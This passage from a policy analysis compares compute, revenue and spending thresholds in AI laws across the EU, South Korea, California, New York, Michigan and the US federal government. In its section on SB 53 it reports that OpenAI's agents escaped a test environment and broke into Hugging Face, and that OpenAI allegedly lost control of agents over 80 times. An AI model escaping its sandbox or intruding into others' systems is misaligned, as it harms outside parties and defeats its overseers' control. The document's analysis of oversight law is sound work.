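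The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. CSIS instead used Epoch AI's estimates to work out which models the rule covered in May 2026. It counted about 18, while Epoch AI's longer list has 33.

### South Korea and the American federal government

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its implementing decree sets a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations for the act's safety duties, which include assessing and reducing risks and preparing for incidents. A system that meets the cutoff has these duties only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a serious, wide-ranging risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

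South Korea requires several conditions at once, which reduces false alarms but adds misses. California does the same for most of its duties by requiring both compute and revenue. The EU accepts either compute or a designation, which has the opposite effect, but it lets developers contest false alarms.

| Rule | Models or developers covered | How the cutoff can change |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological data | Commerce Department |
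| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10²⁶ that cost at least $100 million, and some fine-tuned models | State regulators, from 2027 |
| California SB 53, July 2025 version with committee amendments | All general-purpose models from developers above 10²⁶ and $100 million in revenue | Attorney general, from 2027 |
| California SB 53, as signed | Models above 10²⁶, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | New law, after yearly advice |
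| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Same as California, with a link to New York | New law |
| EU AI Act, strictest category | Models above 10²⁵, and others by designation | Commission, unless Parliament or member states object |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety duties | Systems at or above 10²⁶ that also meet two conditions on technology and risk | Government decree |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, was the source of the 10²⁶ figure in most American state bills. The EU's negotiators also used the order as a reference point. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his administration has since pressed Congress for a light national law that would override state AI laws.

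The administration became more concerned about frontier models after Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A June order created a voluntary program for companies to show the government their models before release. On June 12, the government issued an export directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Because the directive named the models, the government did not have to choose a capability measure, but other developers cannot know what would bring the same restriction on their models.

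Congress has not settled on a cutoff. In October, a draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating there with a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, thinks the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

The estimates partly support him. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10²⁵ operations cost only about $7 million, and Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above that level by the end of 2028. But even 306 models would come from a small part of Silicon Valley. How much the bill would hurt a start-up also depends on the duties it imposes, not just the cutoff.

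Safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise it. In Congress, several senators from both parties are pushing to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argue that this would give companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

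### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. A reportable incident generally has to involve death, injury or loss of property, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk. Because the threshold depends mainly on harm, a more accurate measure of capability would not have made the attack reportable.

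The attack also showed a problem with timing. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, but doesn't require it to publish a report on the model until the model is released to others. Before that, large developers only have to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The main advantage of compute as a measure is that developers know it early, but the law makes little use of this.

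OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap and wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). These incidents would include conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents gained access to five customer datasets. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047.

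California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Neither law has a compute, capability or revenue threshold, so the state doesn't need to prove how much compute OpenAI used to train the models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

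SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law also prohibits business practices that violate other laws. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

The case also shows how much a reporting threshold can leave out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Investigators learned of the others after the attack. If the law had required OpenAI to report such incidents as they happened, the state could have had earlier warning.

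### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some bills deal with the mismatch by covering a company's whole AI program. The July version of SB 53 did this once one of a developer's models crossed the compute cutoff. Michigan's H.B. 4668 goes further by counting a developer's total spending. It would apply to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for their models over 12 months, and more than $5 million on a particular model.

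Michigan's spending cutoff would have covered OpenAI regardless of how efficient GPT-5's final training run was. The company's projected spending on compute for research and development in 2025 was about $9 billion, or 90 times the cutoff. A rule of this kind also covers models that a company uses only internally, and it counts the experiments that most compute estimates leave out.

Spending works better than revenue for this purpose because it comes earlier. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it had sold anything. California's revenue test would exempt it from most of the state law's duties, while Michigan's spending test would cover it.

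Company-based rules miss small companies that make an existing open model more dangerous at little cost. They also cover harmless models from large companies, so regulators still need capability tests to decide which models require safeguards. Foreign developers' spending may be as hard to verify as their compute. These rules therefore suit company-wide duties, such as securing systems and reporting incidents, better than duties tied to one model's capabilities.

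### Moving cutoffs, inference and outside tests

A law could also define the frontier relative to current models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition burdens fairly harmless models. As better models appeared, a moving cutoff would release older ones from the rules, including any that were still dangerous. A developer also couldn't be sure before training whether the law would cover its model, because a rival's release could move the cutoff.

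None of the compute cutoffs in these laws includes inference, and one that did would apply to the same model for some customers but not others. Laws could address inference more simply in the second stage, by requiring developers to test their models with as much computation as a determined attacker could buy and to publish that amount.

The most useful change would be to have someone other than the developer choose and judge the capability tests. OpenAI has called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but companies take part voluntarily. A law could make such tests mandatory for every model above a low compute cutoff and require safeguards for those that exceed a published score.

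The testing workload looks manageable. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so testing 306 models for two weeks each would take one team about 12 years, or six teams about two years. It would take longer if done thoroughly, because biology and hacking tests need different experts. Outside tests would also not cover models below the first cutoff, so the law would still need a power to designate them, like the EU's.

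### Staying just under the line

Any fixed cutoff gives developers a reason to stay slightly below it. For compute, the effect is probably small as long as they use the same training methods. By the scaling laws that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 14.4 percent more compute reduces a model's errors by about 2 percent. A developer planning a run of 1.14 × 10²⁵ operations could get below the EU's cutoff of 10²⁵ with a barely worse model. The regulator would miss a model only slightly stronger than those it already chose to leave out. A developer planning 5 × 10²⁵ would have to give up much more capability or find a more efficient training method, and such methods threaten the rule more than small cuts in compute do.

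California's revenue test is harder to exploit. It adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so moving sales to a sister company doesn't help. A company with $490 million in revenue could postpone some sales until the next year, but few would limit their growth for long to avoid a disclosure law.

Capability scores are easier to lower than compute figures, since a developer can test a model with weak tools or too little time. A developer that writes its own thresholds can raise or reword them instead. SB 53 requires the developer to explain such a change publicly but lets it make the change while it is testing a model that might cross the old threshold. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to judge each model by the thresholds in force when its training began.
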